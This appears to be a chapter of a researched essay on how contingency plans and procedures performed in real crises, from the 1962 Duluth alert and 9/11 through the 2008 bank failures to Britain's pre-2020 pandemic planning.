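Bendor and Hammond showed that simple procedures do not necessarily produce rigid behaviour. They said their argument was theoretical and that they were not claiming any particular agency uses such rules. Their argument did not establish how rigid real organisations are in a crisis, but records relevant to that question had begun to come out a few years earlier.

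### The bear at Duluth

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used declassified American military records to test two theories of dangerous technology against the history of nuclear weapons. High-reliability theorists hold that organisations can run hazardous systems safely if they train hard, put safety first and build in backups. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that have little slack between steps.

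One of Sagan's incidents began on 22 October 1962, when the Air Defense Command carried out a prepared plan to scatter its fighters so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, records that 161 aircraft from 28 squadrons flew to 16 bases with nuclear weapons aboard, the first time the command had ordered such flights. The director of operations for the Pacific Northwest thought the order was a mistake, because such flights were normally allowed only at a higher state of alert. His headquarters called back to check and got the same order.

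The planners had assumed that the aircraft would be away for a few hours, but many stayed away for about a month. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the doorway of the available hangar was 18 inches too low for the tail of an F-106 fighter. At another base, the crews worked, ate and slept in a hangar.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and fired at it. The alarm went out to other bases as a warning of sabotage. According to Sagan in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), a wiring mistake at Volk Field meant that pilots there heard the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead, and they started their engines. The commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove on to the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. The Air Force concluded that the intruder was a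 large animal, probably a bear.

McMullen and colleagues place the klaxon error at Duluth, where the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal and sent its aircraft out. Sagan places it at Volk Field. The two accounts may be compatible, because the 11th was based at Duluth but had moved its dispersed fighters to Volk Field on 23 October. A pilot who remembered waiting on the tarmac at Volk on the night of the error also supports Sagan's location.

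Nearly everyone involved followed the procedure correctly. The guard raised the alarm and the pilots answered the klaxon. The dispersal plan protected the aircraft against one danger, but it had put nuclear weapons on single-seat fighters at a borrowed base whose alarms did not work the way everyone thought. People stopped the sequence by checking with each other, using a telephone and a car.

A procedure can also go ahead because nobody thinks to stop it. Before the alert began, the Air Force had scheduled a test launch of an Atlas intercontinental missile from California. According to Sagan's account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), crews were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. They launched the test missile anyway, at four in the morning on 26 October, without further orders from Washington.

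Sagan thought the record favoured normal accident theory. Supporters of high reliability theory can answer that no weapon went off, and that the commander's telephone call was the kind of backup they recommend. Near misses can support either theory, so they are poor evidence for choosing between them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability researchers' conclusions in particular have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Sagan's narrower finding, that an alert plan is itself a large operation and can cause accidents, does not depend on either theory.

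### Plans that nobody could carry out

While Sagan's procedures worked too readily, Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, studied plans that could not have worked at all. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 1999) examines plans for rebuilding society after nuclear war, evacuating large populations after a nuclear meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. In all these cases the planners had little or no relevant experience, so they treated the unknown event as a larger version of something familiar. They wrote the plans because regulators and the public expected them. Clarke argued that the main use of these fantasy documents was rhetorical, to show that somebody was in control.

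The Alaskan oil plan is the one that was tested in a real spill. Alyeska, a consortium of oil companies, ran the pipeline terminal at Valdez. The federal government approved Alyeska's spill plan in June 1977, nine days before oil flowed, although state agencies had called it "inadequate and unacceptable". A later version included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, described as highly unlikely. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled about a quarter of a million barrels. Alyeska had promised to have equipment on the scene within about five hours, but the barge meant to carry it was out of service and arrived after about fourteen. The equipment could not handle that much oil.

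The industry argued that the approvals had been serious and that nobody had hidden the plan's limits. Reviewers knew from the plan that a spill of only a few thousand barrels would put oil on the shore even in the best conditions. This is a fair answer to a charge of deceit, but Clarke's case does not depend on deceit, because people can know that a plan is inadequate and still take comfort from having it.

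Alaska's next steps provide a better defence. The state gave Alyeska 38 days to produce an interim plan with a two-hour deadline for starting containment. Company experts modelled it on the system at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, and legislators later wrote parts of it into Alaskan law, including a standard for how much oil a company must be able to handle. Planners can therefore replace a fantasy document with a plan that names actual boats, people and hours, if somebody with authority insists. *Mission Impossible?*, by Allan McConnell and Lynn Drennan (2006), makes a related argument, listing many obstacles to crisis planning but treating them as reasons to plan better.

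Neither reply fully answers Clarke. No tanker has since spilled as much oil in Alaska, so the new system has succeeded only in exercises. Some oil companies elsewhere did not learn the lesson. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke after BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's response plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live there, which suggests that the passage was copied from a plan for the Arctic.

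### The sociologists' case for improvisation

If planners cannot foresee the worst events, responders will have to improvise, and disaster sociologists have long thought that they do it well. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963 and sent teams into the field after floods, earthquakes and explosions. The teams found little panic. Survivors did much of the early rescue work, and new groups formed to do jobs that no agency had planned for.

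Dynes (1994), in *Community Emergency Planning*, blamed many bad plans on a military analogy that led planners to expect chaos and write rules for command and control. He argued that they should instead expect people to keep behaving sensibly and focus on helping them coordinate. Quarantelli (1997), in *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters*, distinguished the demands of the disaster itself, such as sandbagging in a flood, from the demands of responding to it, such as mobilising people, sharing information and dividing up work. Every large response involves this second set of demands, so planners can prepare for them without guessing which disaster will come.

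New York's emergency operations centre was in a building at the World Trade Center. Officials evacuated it on the morning of 11 September 2001, and the building collapsed that afternoon. Within days they had built a replacement on a Hudson River pier. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, in *Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), point out that the city had lost the building but still had the people, who knew each other and remembered how the old centre worked.

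Meanwhile ferries, tugs and private boats had carried several hundred thousand people off Manhattan. Nobody had written a plan for this. Captains began on their own, the Coast Guard called for all available boats, and its officers set aside some of the safety rules they normally enforced. Most of the captains already knew the harbour and one another.

The researchers' fieldwork cannot make up for the lack of a comparison group, or for the fact that a famous success is more likely to be studied than an improvisation that quietly fails. Still, their best cases show experienced people improvising, and in New York those people used relationships and skills they had before the disaster. This is close to Eisenhower's view that planning matters more than plans.

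### A randomised trial of crisis checklists

Simulated emergencies come close to providing a comparison that real crises cannot, between following a prepared procedure and working from memory. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals work through 106 simulated emergencies, including cardiac arrest and severe allergic reaction. Each team used a set of checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory for the rest. The researchers counted how many critical steps the teams missed.

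Working from memory, the teams missed 23 per cent of the steps, compared with 6 per cent when they used checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

These trained staff left out almost a quarter of the steps they should have taken, even though handling such crises was part of their job. Stress and divided attention probably explain much of this. Improvisation seems unlikely to have helped, since the right steps were already known.

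The patient in the trial was a mannequin, and the teams knew that researchers were watching. The trial counted missed steps, so it could not show how many patients would have lived. Another limit is that each emergency had a matching checklist. In terms of the threshold test, the researchers set p, the chance that the plan fits, close to 1, and measured the gain. They did not measure the loss when a team picks up a checklist for the wrong emergency.

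Evidence from real operations is thinner. Sara Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2016) surveyed trainee anaesthetists after their hospital had put emergency manuals in its operating rooms. About 45 per cent had used one in a real crisis within 15 months. Roughly four in five of those thought it had helped the team give better care, and the rest were neutral. These are the opinions of people who had trained with the manuals. Shehnaz Alidina and colleagues (2018) surveyed clinicians who had downloaded such aids and found that regular use was more common where managers supported the aids and gave staff time to train.

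Ontario required its hospitals to use a related kind of checklist, a routine set of safety checks before, during and after every operation. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths at 101 hospitals before and after each one adopted it. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although hospitals reported that their staff almost always completed the list. The crisis checklists had a different purpose, but with either kind, a completed form is weak evidence that an order from above has changed what staff do.

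### The hijacking protocol on 11 September 2001

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes a procedure that did not match the emergency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, and the military had a joint protocol for hijackings. It was written for a hijacking in which the aircraft would be easy to identify, there would be time to pass requests up the chain of command, and the hijackers would want to land somewhere. The pilot would alert controllers by radio or by setting a special code on the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on radar. FAA headquarters would ask the Pentagon for help, and fighters would follow the airliner from five miles behind. The Commission judged the protocol "unsuited in every respect for what was about to happen".

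Hijackers took over American Airlines Flight 11 at about 8.14 in the morning and switched off its transponder. Controllers in Boston realised about ten minutes later that it was a hijacking. They passed the news up to FAA headquarters, which did not ask the Pentagon for fighters. The Boston controllers also bypassed the protocol by calling the military directly, reaching the north-eastern air defence sector at 8.38. The aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8.46. The direct call gave the military nine minutes' warning, the most it got for any of the four hijacked flights.

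Following routine did more harm later in the morning. At 9.24 commanders scrambled fighters from Langley in Virginia because of a false report that Flight 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. The order gave no target location, and the pilots followed a generic flight plan, written to get aircraft quickly out of local airspace, that took them east over the sea. They were about 150 miles from Washington when American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon at 9.37.

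A few minutes afterwards Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport. Controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft without an accident. Nobody had ever given that order before, but landing aircraft was routine work for controllers, and Allison's model would predict that they could do it well.

### The engine checklist on Flight 1549

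On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 2,800 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and asked his first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, for the checklist for the loss of both engines. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 accident report, the three-page Airbus checklist was written for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have many minutes to try restarting the engines. Sullenberger and Skiles had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft reached the Hudson River, and they got through about a third of the checklist.

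All 155 people on board survived. The Board thought the crew was right to use the checklist, since it was the closest match in the handbook. But Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting for Skiles to reach that step. This kept the aircraft's electrical power and its automatic protection against stalling, and the Board found that it improved the outcome. The Board recommended that manufacturers write checklists for losing both engines at low altitude.

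Skiles worked through the checklist while Sullenberger flew and chose where to come down. The crew neither threw the plan away, as Eisenhower recommended, nor followed it to the end. With two pilots, one could follow the procedure while the other dealt with what it left out, but a single pilot would have had to choose between those tasks.

### What prepared steps need

These researchers and investigators point to similar conditions for following a procedure. One is that people can recognise the event it was written for. An anaesthetist can see from the monitor that a heart has stopped, but on 11 September the expected signal never came, and at Volk Field pilots heard a signal for something that had not happened. Clarke's planners were worse off because they had never seen the event they were writing about.

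The procedure also has to be short enough for the time available, which may be much less than its writers expected. The operating-room checklists were brief guides to a single emergency that a team could read aloud while working. The engine checklist would probably have been short enough at 30,000 feet. These cases don't establish a general limit on length, so planners are better off timing a rehearsal than counting pages.

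Practice matters in every account, including the sociologists', but the evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. The checklist trial did not compare trained with untrained teams, and hospitals that make time for training may differ from others in other ways. The clearest support comes from cases where things went wrong. The crews at Volk Field were using unfamiliar facilities, and the Langley pilots misread an order that left out its usual details.

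People also need permission to depart from the steps. American aviation rules allow a pilot in an emergency to break any flight rule to the extent that the emergency requires. Boston's controllers had no such clause for the hijacking protocol but departed from it anyway, and the captains and Coast Guard officers in New York harbour did the same with their own procedures. Permission is harder to give when the procedure controls a weapon. A fighter pilot with a nuclear rocket should be free to stop at any point, but should not be equally free to improvise an attack. Planners can let many people stop a procedure and only a few go beyond it, although such a rule would have made the harbour evacuation much slower.

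## 2008: bank failures with no plan for closing a large institution

Unlike the pilots and air traffic controllers in earlier emergencies, who had procedures they could depart from, American officials had no procedure for closing a firm like the investment bank Lehman Brothers when it ran out of money in September 2008. They also had no legal power to carry one out. British officials had faced the same problem a year earlier, although they had known about it for some time.

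### British exercises before Northern Rock

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, depended on short-term borrowing that became hard to get in August 2007. On 14 September it announced that the Bank of England was lending it emergency money. Savers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days, until the Treasury promised on 17 September to guarantee their deposits.

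According to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (National Audit Office, 2009), the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, had rehearsed a similar crisis before the run on Northern Rock. In 2004 officials tested what they could do if a major institution ran short of cash. The report on that exercise noted that they had hardly worked out how to deal with an insolvent firm whose failure could spread, or who would do it. In 2005 they concluded that their only legal options were to let a bank fail or bail it out, and that these would not be enough in a crisis. The Treasury did not make the problem a priority while the economy was doing well. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the three bodies decided to develop a special insolvency procedure for banks. They published their first discussion paper in October 2007, a month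 after the run.

The exercises had exposed the gap, but the Treasury was slow to close it. The National Audit Office recommended that officials set target dates for acting on lessons from future exercises. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said the Treasury "was caught flat-footed", according to Bdaily's *Treasury were 'flat-footed' over Rock* (2009).

In September 2007 the Treasury had few good options for Northern Rock. Ordinary insolvency would have locked savers out of their accounts for months and might have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. The bank closed accounts by hand, and estimated that repaying everyone would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. The government had no law for nationalising the bank, not even a draft, and took it over on 22 February 2008 under an emergency Act. The five-month delay was only partly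 due to the missing law. The Treasury also preferred a private buyer and spent much of that time waiting for one.

When another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble in September 2008, the Treasury could use the same Act. The National Audit Office found that having the powers ready was crucial to acting quickly. Officials had also been watching the company and had just spent a year dealing with Northern Rock, and that experience also helped.

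### What a plan for Lehman would have needed

The United States had an agency that routinely closed banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over insured banks when they fail. The FDIC (2011) described its process in a study of Lehman. Final planning normally starts 90 to 100 days before a closure. Staff collect information about the bank, value its assets and identify those a buyer is likely to refuse. They invite qualified bidders to inspect the books in confidence. When the bank closes, the FDIC can sell it whole or in parts, or keep it running under temporary management while it looks for a buyer.

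The FDIC's process for closing failed banks did not cover Lehman, which was an investment bank. Lehman was also harder to take apart, because its companies depended on one another. The parent company guaranteed the obligations of its American brokerage and funded other parts of the group. The brokerage employed staff for much of the firm, including some foreign subsidiaries, and ran computer systems that the whole firm used. The London brokerage handled overseas trades for the American one's clients. A plan would have needed a map of these connections, money to keep essential operations going, willing buyers and an understanding with British regulators.

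Officials had no plan for closing Lehman, but from March 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, monitored it on site every day. Lehman began planning an orderly closure only in its last days. The plan allowed six months and assumed that the New York Fed would help. On 14 September, after weekend talks on selling Lehman to the British bank Barclays failed, the New York Fed said that it would not fund Lehman without that sale. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at half past one the next morning. Officials and their critics still argue about whether the Federal Reserve could legally have rescued it.

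### The "Break the Glass" memo

When Henry Paulson became US Treasury secretary in 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. They considered terrorist attacks, blackouts and the failure of a major institution, and prepared broad outlines of a response. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with financing from the Federal Reserve. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls that the Treasury took this as a sign that it had "better get to work on contingency plans".

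Phillip Swagel was then the Treasury's chief economist, and he wrote the plan with Neel Kashkari, another of Paulson's advisers. They called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Three other officials, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, date Paulson's request to February, before Bear Stearns failed. All four of the memo's options were meant to repair banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses:

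- Buy bad mortgage assets from the banks.
- Leave the assets with the banks and insure them against losses.
- Buy shares in the banks.
- Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, which borrowers would be more likely to repay.

Swagel and Kashkari envisioned a fund of $500 billion. They were working from a forecast that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities, and thought a mix of government purchases and new private investment would roughly cover the losses. The memo went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April as officials discussed it within the Treasury and with the Federal Reserve in Washington and New York. According to McCormick's *Break the Glass* (2023), Paulson took both men to see Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, in April. Ten years later, Kashkari described the memo as ten pages with "No details,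 just concepts."

By that description, it was less a contingency plan than a list of actions that the Treasury had no legal authority to take, with the details still to be worked out. Every option was a way of keeping banks open, so none dealt with the problem that Lehman would pose.

Swagel says the Treasury did not ask Congress for the authority because it had no prospect of getting it. The economy was still growing, and the government was about to send tax rebates to households. Congress would also have expected the Treasury to spend the money at once. Paulson and Bernanke could make the request only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then, Swagel writes, it "could well be too late." Jester and colleagues add the fear that a refused request might set off the collapse.

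Events that summer partly support this. On 13 July, with investors losing confidence in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Paulson asked for powers to lend to them and invest in them. Congress passed the law in 17 days. Paulson had hoped that having the powers would make using them unnecessary, but the government took over both companies on 7 September. Congress was evidently willing to grant standby powers once a crisis was visible, but no such crisis was visible at the banks in April. Still, the Treasury could have drafted a bill and detailed terms without anyone's permission, and it seems to have done most of that work only after Lehman failed.

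### From buying assets to buying shares

On 17 September, two days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Treasury and Federal Reserve staff worked late into the night on a response. Swagel writes that the main options for the banks were "familiar" from the spring. The next evening Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that they wanted authority to buy the banks' bad assets. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion.

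A section barring courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions caused an uproar. Swagel later called the request's brevity a communications mistake. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 per cent that day. An amended version became law on 3 October.

The law defined troubled assets first as mortgages and securities based on them. A second definition covered any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, considered it necessary to buy for financial stability. This was broad enough to include bank shares. Jester and colleagues write that they had doubts about relying on asset purchases alone and wanted any law to give the Treasury broad authority.

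Paulson had favoured buying assets since the spring. He disliked government ownership of banks and thought talk of it would frighten investors. He also expected that announcing a large fund would raise the price of mortgage assets, and so improve the banks' accounts before the Treasury had spent much. Swagel insists that this was a sincere plan and that Paulson turned to shares only because markets kept getting worse. Jester and colleagues put the change slightly earlier, writing that Paulson told President George W. Bush, while Congress was still considering the bill, that buying shares would probably be necessary. Both accounts can be true if Paulson expected to need both methods. On 3 October he asked how soon the Treasury could start buying assets, and he also told his staff, "Figure out a way we can put equity into these companies."

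Buying assets turned out to be slow. The Treasury planned to use reverse auctions, in which banks would compete to sell at the lowest price. But there were more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, and advisers said that even test auctions for a few hundred million dollars would probably have to wait until December. Buying shares in banks could also support more lending per dollar. Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets removed a dollar of assets from a bank.

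Staff had already been working on a scheme in which the government would match whatever a bank raised from private investors. By October almost no private investors were left, so officials dropped the matching and wrote new terms between 9 and 13 October. On the 13th the heads of the nine largest American banks agreed at the Treasury to take the money. The government announced the programme the next day.

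The Treasury set aside $250 billion to buy preferred shares in banks. These shares pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote. Each bank could sell the Treasury shares worth between 1 and 3 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. The dividend was 5 per cent for five years and 9 per cent after that. The Treasury kept the terms attractive because it had no power to make a healthy bank accept.

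The extra interest that banks charged each other for one-month loans, a common measure of distrust between them, fell from about 3.5 percentage points to 1. The FDIC announced a guarantee of new bank debt at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the share purchases alone.

Work on the auctions continued until 26 October, when Paulson and his senior staff decided to drop them. The system was nearly ready, but it would probably have bought only $5 billion to $10 billion of assets a month. Paulson announced the decision on 12 November.

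### How much time the memo saved

The dates make it possible to compare what the memo supplied with the work still to be done in the crisis.

| Task | When officials did it | What the memo had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on a first approach | 17 to 18 September | The main options, already discussed with the Federal Reserve |
| Write the request to Congress | By 20 September | The idea of a very large fund |
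| Pass the law | 20 September to 3 October | Nothing |
| Write terms for buying shares | 9 to 13 October | The idea |
| Design the auctions | September to late October; never held | The idea |

The memo probably saved a day or two at the start. Officials might have moved as fast without it, because people in the markets had been urging the Treasury for months to buy bad assets, and Swagel says the memo grew out of their advice. McCormick writes that the memo formed "the bones" of the rescue programme, which is fair as a description of the ideas. Swagel's account is useful, but he wrote the memo himself and concedes that readers will find the account defensive.

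If the terms for buying shares had been ready on 3 October, the programme might have started about a week earlier, assuming the terms still fitted. The matching scheme was an attempt at such terms, and it failed because it wrongly relied on private investors being there to match.

The memo doesn't seem to have steered officials towards the option they later dropped. It also listed share purchases, and Paulson's preference came from his own views and from what he thought Congress would accept. Others argued for buying shares at the time. A Brookings (2008) essay, published while the Treasury was reportedly considering the change, said that buying securities directly from banks might restore confidence more effectively than buying their troubled assets. Swagel responds to such critics that House Republicans would never have voted for what looked like nationalisation. Nobody can test that, but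 the House did at first reject even the milder version.

In the terms of the five fates, officials used the memo as a menu, choosing one option and then replacing it with another. The law's second definition made the switch easy, and the wrong first choice delayed officials by at most the ten days between the law and the announcement to the banks. The loss of trust was more serious. Many people in Congress and the press suspected that the Treasury had asked for the money under false pretences. By early November officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the $700 billion, and they felt they could not again request money for one purpose and spend it on another.

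### The cost of Lehman's unplanned bankruptcy

Bryan Marsal, a specialist in failing companies who ran what was left of Lehman, said in December 2008 that the sudden bankruptcy filing had destroyed $75 billion that better preparation would have saved. He thought creditors with claims of $200 billion might otherwise have got back close to half (Foley, 2008, *Chaotic end to Lehmans 'cost $75bn in value'*).

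An analysis by Marsal's firm, summarised in ABA Journal, put the loss at $50 billion to $75 billion and attributed part of it to cancelled derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Many of Lehman's derivatives allowed the other party to cancel if Lehman defaulted, and the filing led to 900,000 cancellations, including contracts on which Lehman was due money. The firm thought that a few weeks' delay would have given Lehman time to transfer or unwind these contracts and to sell assets before the bankruptcy pushed their prices down. By 2010 Marsal was saying that 90 days' notice would have saved $75 billion to $100 billion, according to PERE's *Slow and steady saves the value* (2010).

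Marsal knew the estate better than anyone, but he was also trying to recover money for its creditors and had some reason to blame others' handling of the filing. Rose-Smith and Segal (2009) reported that he called it "a grave miscalculation by the Treasury and the Fed".

Ten years after the failure, economists at the New York Fed, which had refused Lehman the money, published a separate estimate on their blog, Liberty Street Economics. They put the value destroyed at $46 billion to $63 billion. That included $6 billion in fees and expenses, $15 billion that creditors lost by having their money tied up, and up to $19 billion in indirect costs, such as business lost before the filing. The largest item was $23 billion, for the lost relationships between Lehman and the companies whose shares it had helped to sell.

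The two estimates overlap, but Marsal's covers what a few weeks or months of preparation would have saved, while the economists' covers the total cost of the bankruptcy. Even a well-planned closure would have needed lawyers, and Lehman's clients would have lost their bank unless a buyer kept the business going. The economists also warn that some of the losses were probably due to Lehman's general distress or were gains to somebody else. The cost of having no plan is therefore likely to be well below their total.

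Neither estimate includes the damage outside Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund in which investors kept cash they thought was safe, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. Investors tried to withdraw about $40 billion from it in two days. By the FDIC's count, investors took about $310 billion out of American money market funds that week, while Swagel gives a net figure of roughly $200 billion for the two weeks to 19 September. The Treasury had assumed investors had known about Lehman's troubles for months and had time to prepare. Swagel admits that officials did not expect the run on the Reserve fund, or foreign investors' surprise that the government had let Lehman fail.

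### The FDIC's version of events

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the FDIC power to close large financial firms other than insured banks. The Act also required such firms to write plans for their own closure, known as living wills. The limits of these plans became clearer in March 2023. In a 2011 study, the FDIC described how it would have handled Lehman if the Act had been in force.

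In the FDIC's hypothetical version, its staff are already working at Lehman when Bear Stearns fails in March 2008. In the spring, regulators tell Lehman's directors that there will be no rescue and give them until July to sell the firm or raise money. If the directors do neither, the FDIC invites bids in August, offering either to share the losses on the worst assets or to leave those assets out of the sale. In early September, it closes the parent company and sells the business to Barclays the same day.

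The study estimated that creditors would have recovered about 97 cents on the dollar, except for holders of subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt. Lehman's parent company had $210 billion in assets, of which possible buyers had questioned $50 billion to $70 billion. The FDIC assumed a loss of $40 billion. Shareholders would have absorbed the first $20 billion and subordinated debt holders the next $15 billion. The remaining $5 billion, spread over about $175 billion of other debts, would have been a loss of just under 3 per cent. Under the bankruptcy plan of January 2011, senior unsecured creditors could expect 21.4 cents on the dollar.

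Larger losses on the questionable assets would not have closed the gap. Even if all $70 billion had been worthless, the same calculation would have given creditors 80 cents on the dollar. The result depends far more on the other $140 billion keeping its value, which required a buyer to take over a working business before customers and trading partners left. The FDIC also assumed that nobody would call on the parent company's guarantees of its subsidiaries. Creditors ultimately did better than the 2011 forecast. New York Fed economists found that they recovered about a third of their claims or more, largely because asset prices rebounded during the long bankruptcy.

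*FDIC Posits Alternate History for Lehman* (Adler, 2011) collected reactions to the FDIC's study of Lehman. Bradley Sabel, a lawyer who had worked at the New York Fed, said the FDIC had "the benefit of hindsight" and that in a real crisis news gets out and people start running. Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did not believe the FDIC would have been much quicker than a bankruptcy court. Dwight Smith, another lawyer, thought the study showed that the new procedure was better than bankruptcy, but not that it would end government rescues.

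Hindsight matters most for the starting date. One hundred days before the bankruptcy was 7 June 2008. Around then Lehman announced a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion, and on 12 June it raised $6 billion from investors. An official might reasonably have taken the new money as a reason to wait. The FDIC argues that its staff should be inside large firms all the time, so that their arrival doesn't alarm anyone and the work is under way before officials have to judge which firm will fail.

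Several of Adler's interviewees accepted another of the FDIC's arguments, that Lehman's directors would have tried harder to sell if they had not expected a rescue. In late August, when Lehman's shares were at $17.50, a Korean state bank reportedly suggested paying $6.40 each. Directors who knew that shareholders would otherwise get nothing might have pursued that offer.

The FDIC's record with ordinary banks gives some support to this. It prepared to close 150 of them between 1995 and 2007, and only 56 failed. The agency says that starting these preparations often pushed managers to find a buyer or new money. Between 2008 and 2010, when both were scarce, 110 of 432 banks avoided failure. Some would have survived anyway, and most were much simpler than Lehman. But the survivors show that a regulator can prepare to close a bank without causing it to fail.

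## Early 2020: influenza plans in Britain and the United States

In January 2020 British and American health officials had plans for roughly the right kind of emergency, which bank regulators had lacked in 2008. Most of the planning was for influenza, but the virus that reached both countries that month was a coronavirus, which belongs to a different family. Britain had one national strategy, which was by then eight years old. The United States had several plans, and officials later disagreed about which was in force.

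### Britain's strategy of 2011

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* replaced a 2007 framework and drew on the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. The UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all adopted it.

The planners began with a "reasonable worst case" in which up to half the population would fall ill in one or more waves of 15 weeks, and up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of her public inquiry into the pandemic, calculated that this meant up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020. The department thought it improbable that a virus would be both so widespread and so deadly, so it asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths. Perhaps half of them would come in the worst three weeks, an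 average of up to 7,500 a day.

The planners assumed that nobody could stop the virus because it would spread too fast and too widely, and that trying to halt it would be a "waste of public health resources and capacity". There are some grounds for this view with influenza. Symptoms typically appear two or three days after infection, so by the time officials have found a patient's contacts, those contacts may already have infected others. The department also cited modelling which found that cutting air travel to Britain by 90 per cent would delay the peak by one to two weeks, and that cutting it by 99.9 per cent might delay the wave by two months. The department expected a vaccine to take at least four to six months, though a two-month delay may look valuable in hindsight.

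Medicine was therefore the main defence. The government stockpiled two antiviral drugs, oseltamivir and zanamivir, which shorten influenza by half a day to a day if patients take them within two days of falling ill. It hoped they would also reduce complications and deaths. Antibiotics would treat the bacterial infections that often follow influenza. The department did not expect a vaccine to affect the first wave.

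Under the plan, people who were well would carry on as normal. The government did not plan to close borders, stop mass gatherings or control public transport, and the department thought the gatherings might help morale. Individual schools might close early on, but once the virus was established, most would stay open unless the pandemic was very severe. Public health teams would test the first patients and trace their contacts only until the virus was spreading between people with no known link to earlier cases. After that, the health service would concentrate on treating the sick.

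Nobody had planned a lockdown, meaning a legal order for most people to stay at home. The department presumed that people would follow advice voluntarily. It noted that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 let ministers make regulations against a serious and imminent threat. It gave SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, as an example of such a threat.

In a sentence that mattered a good deal later, the department wrote that its plans could be adapted for other diseases, such as an outbreak of SARS "in health care settings, with an altogether different pattern of infectivity". Its planners were evidently thinking of hospital outbreaks and did not describe a coronavirus spreading through the whole population.

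### What the exercises showed

Hallett's timeline lists 13 main British exercises between 2003 and 2018, five of which used a coronavirus scenario. None of the 13 tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

The most useful of the five was Exercise Alice, held in February 2016. It dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that had caused a large outbreak in South Korea the year before. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, whether to use hotels for isolation, and whether the law allowed officials to restrict people's movements. The exercise produced 12 actions, which included developing a test for the virus with a plan for expanding capacity, writing a briefing on South Korea,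 and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

The Department of Health did not assign the actions to anyone. It never produced the South Korean briefing or the work on quarantine, though its most senior civil servant, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that it had partly completed some of the other actions. A separate project on how East Asian countries used quarantine stopped when the department reviewed its workload. In September 2020 the department conceded that understanding the Asian response better might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

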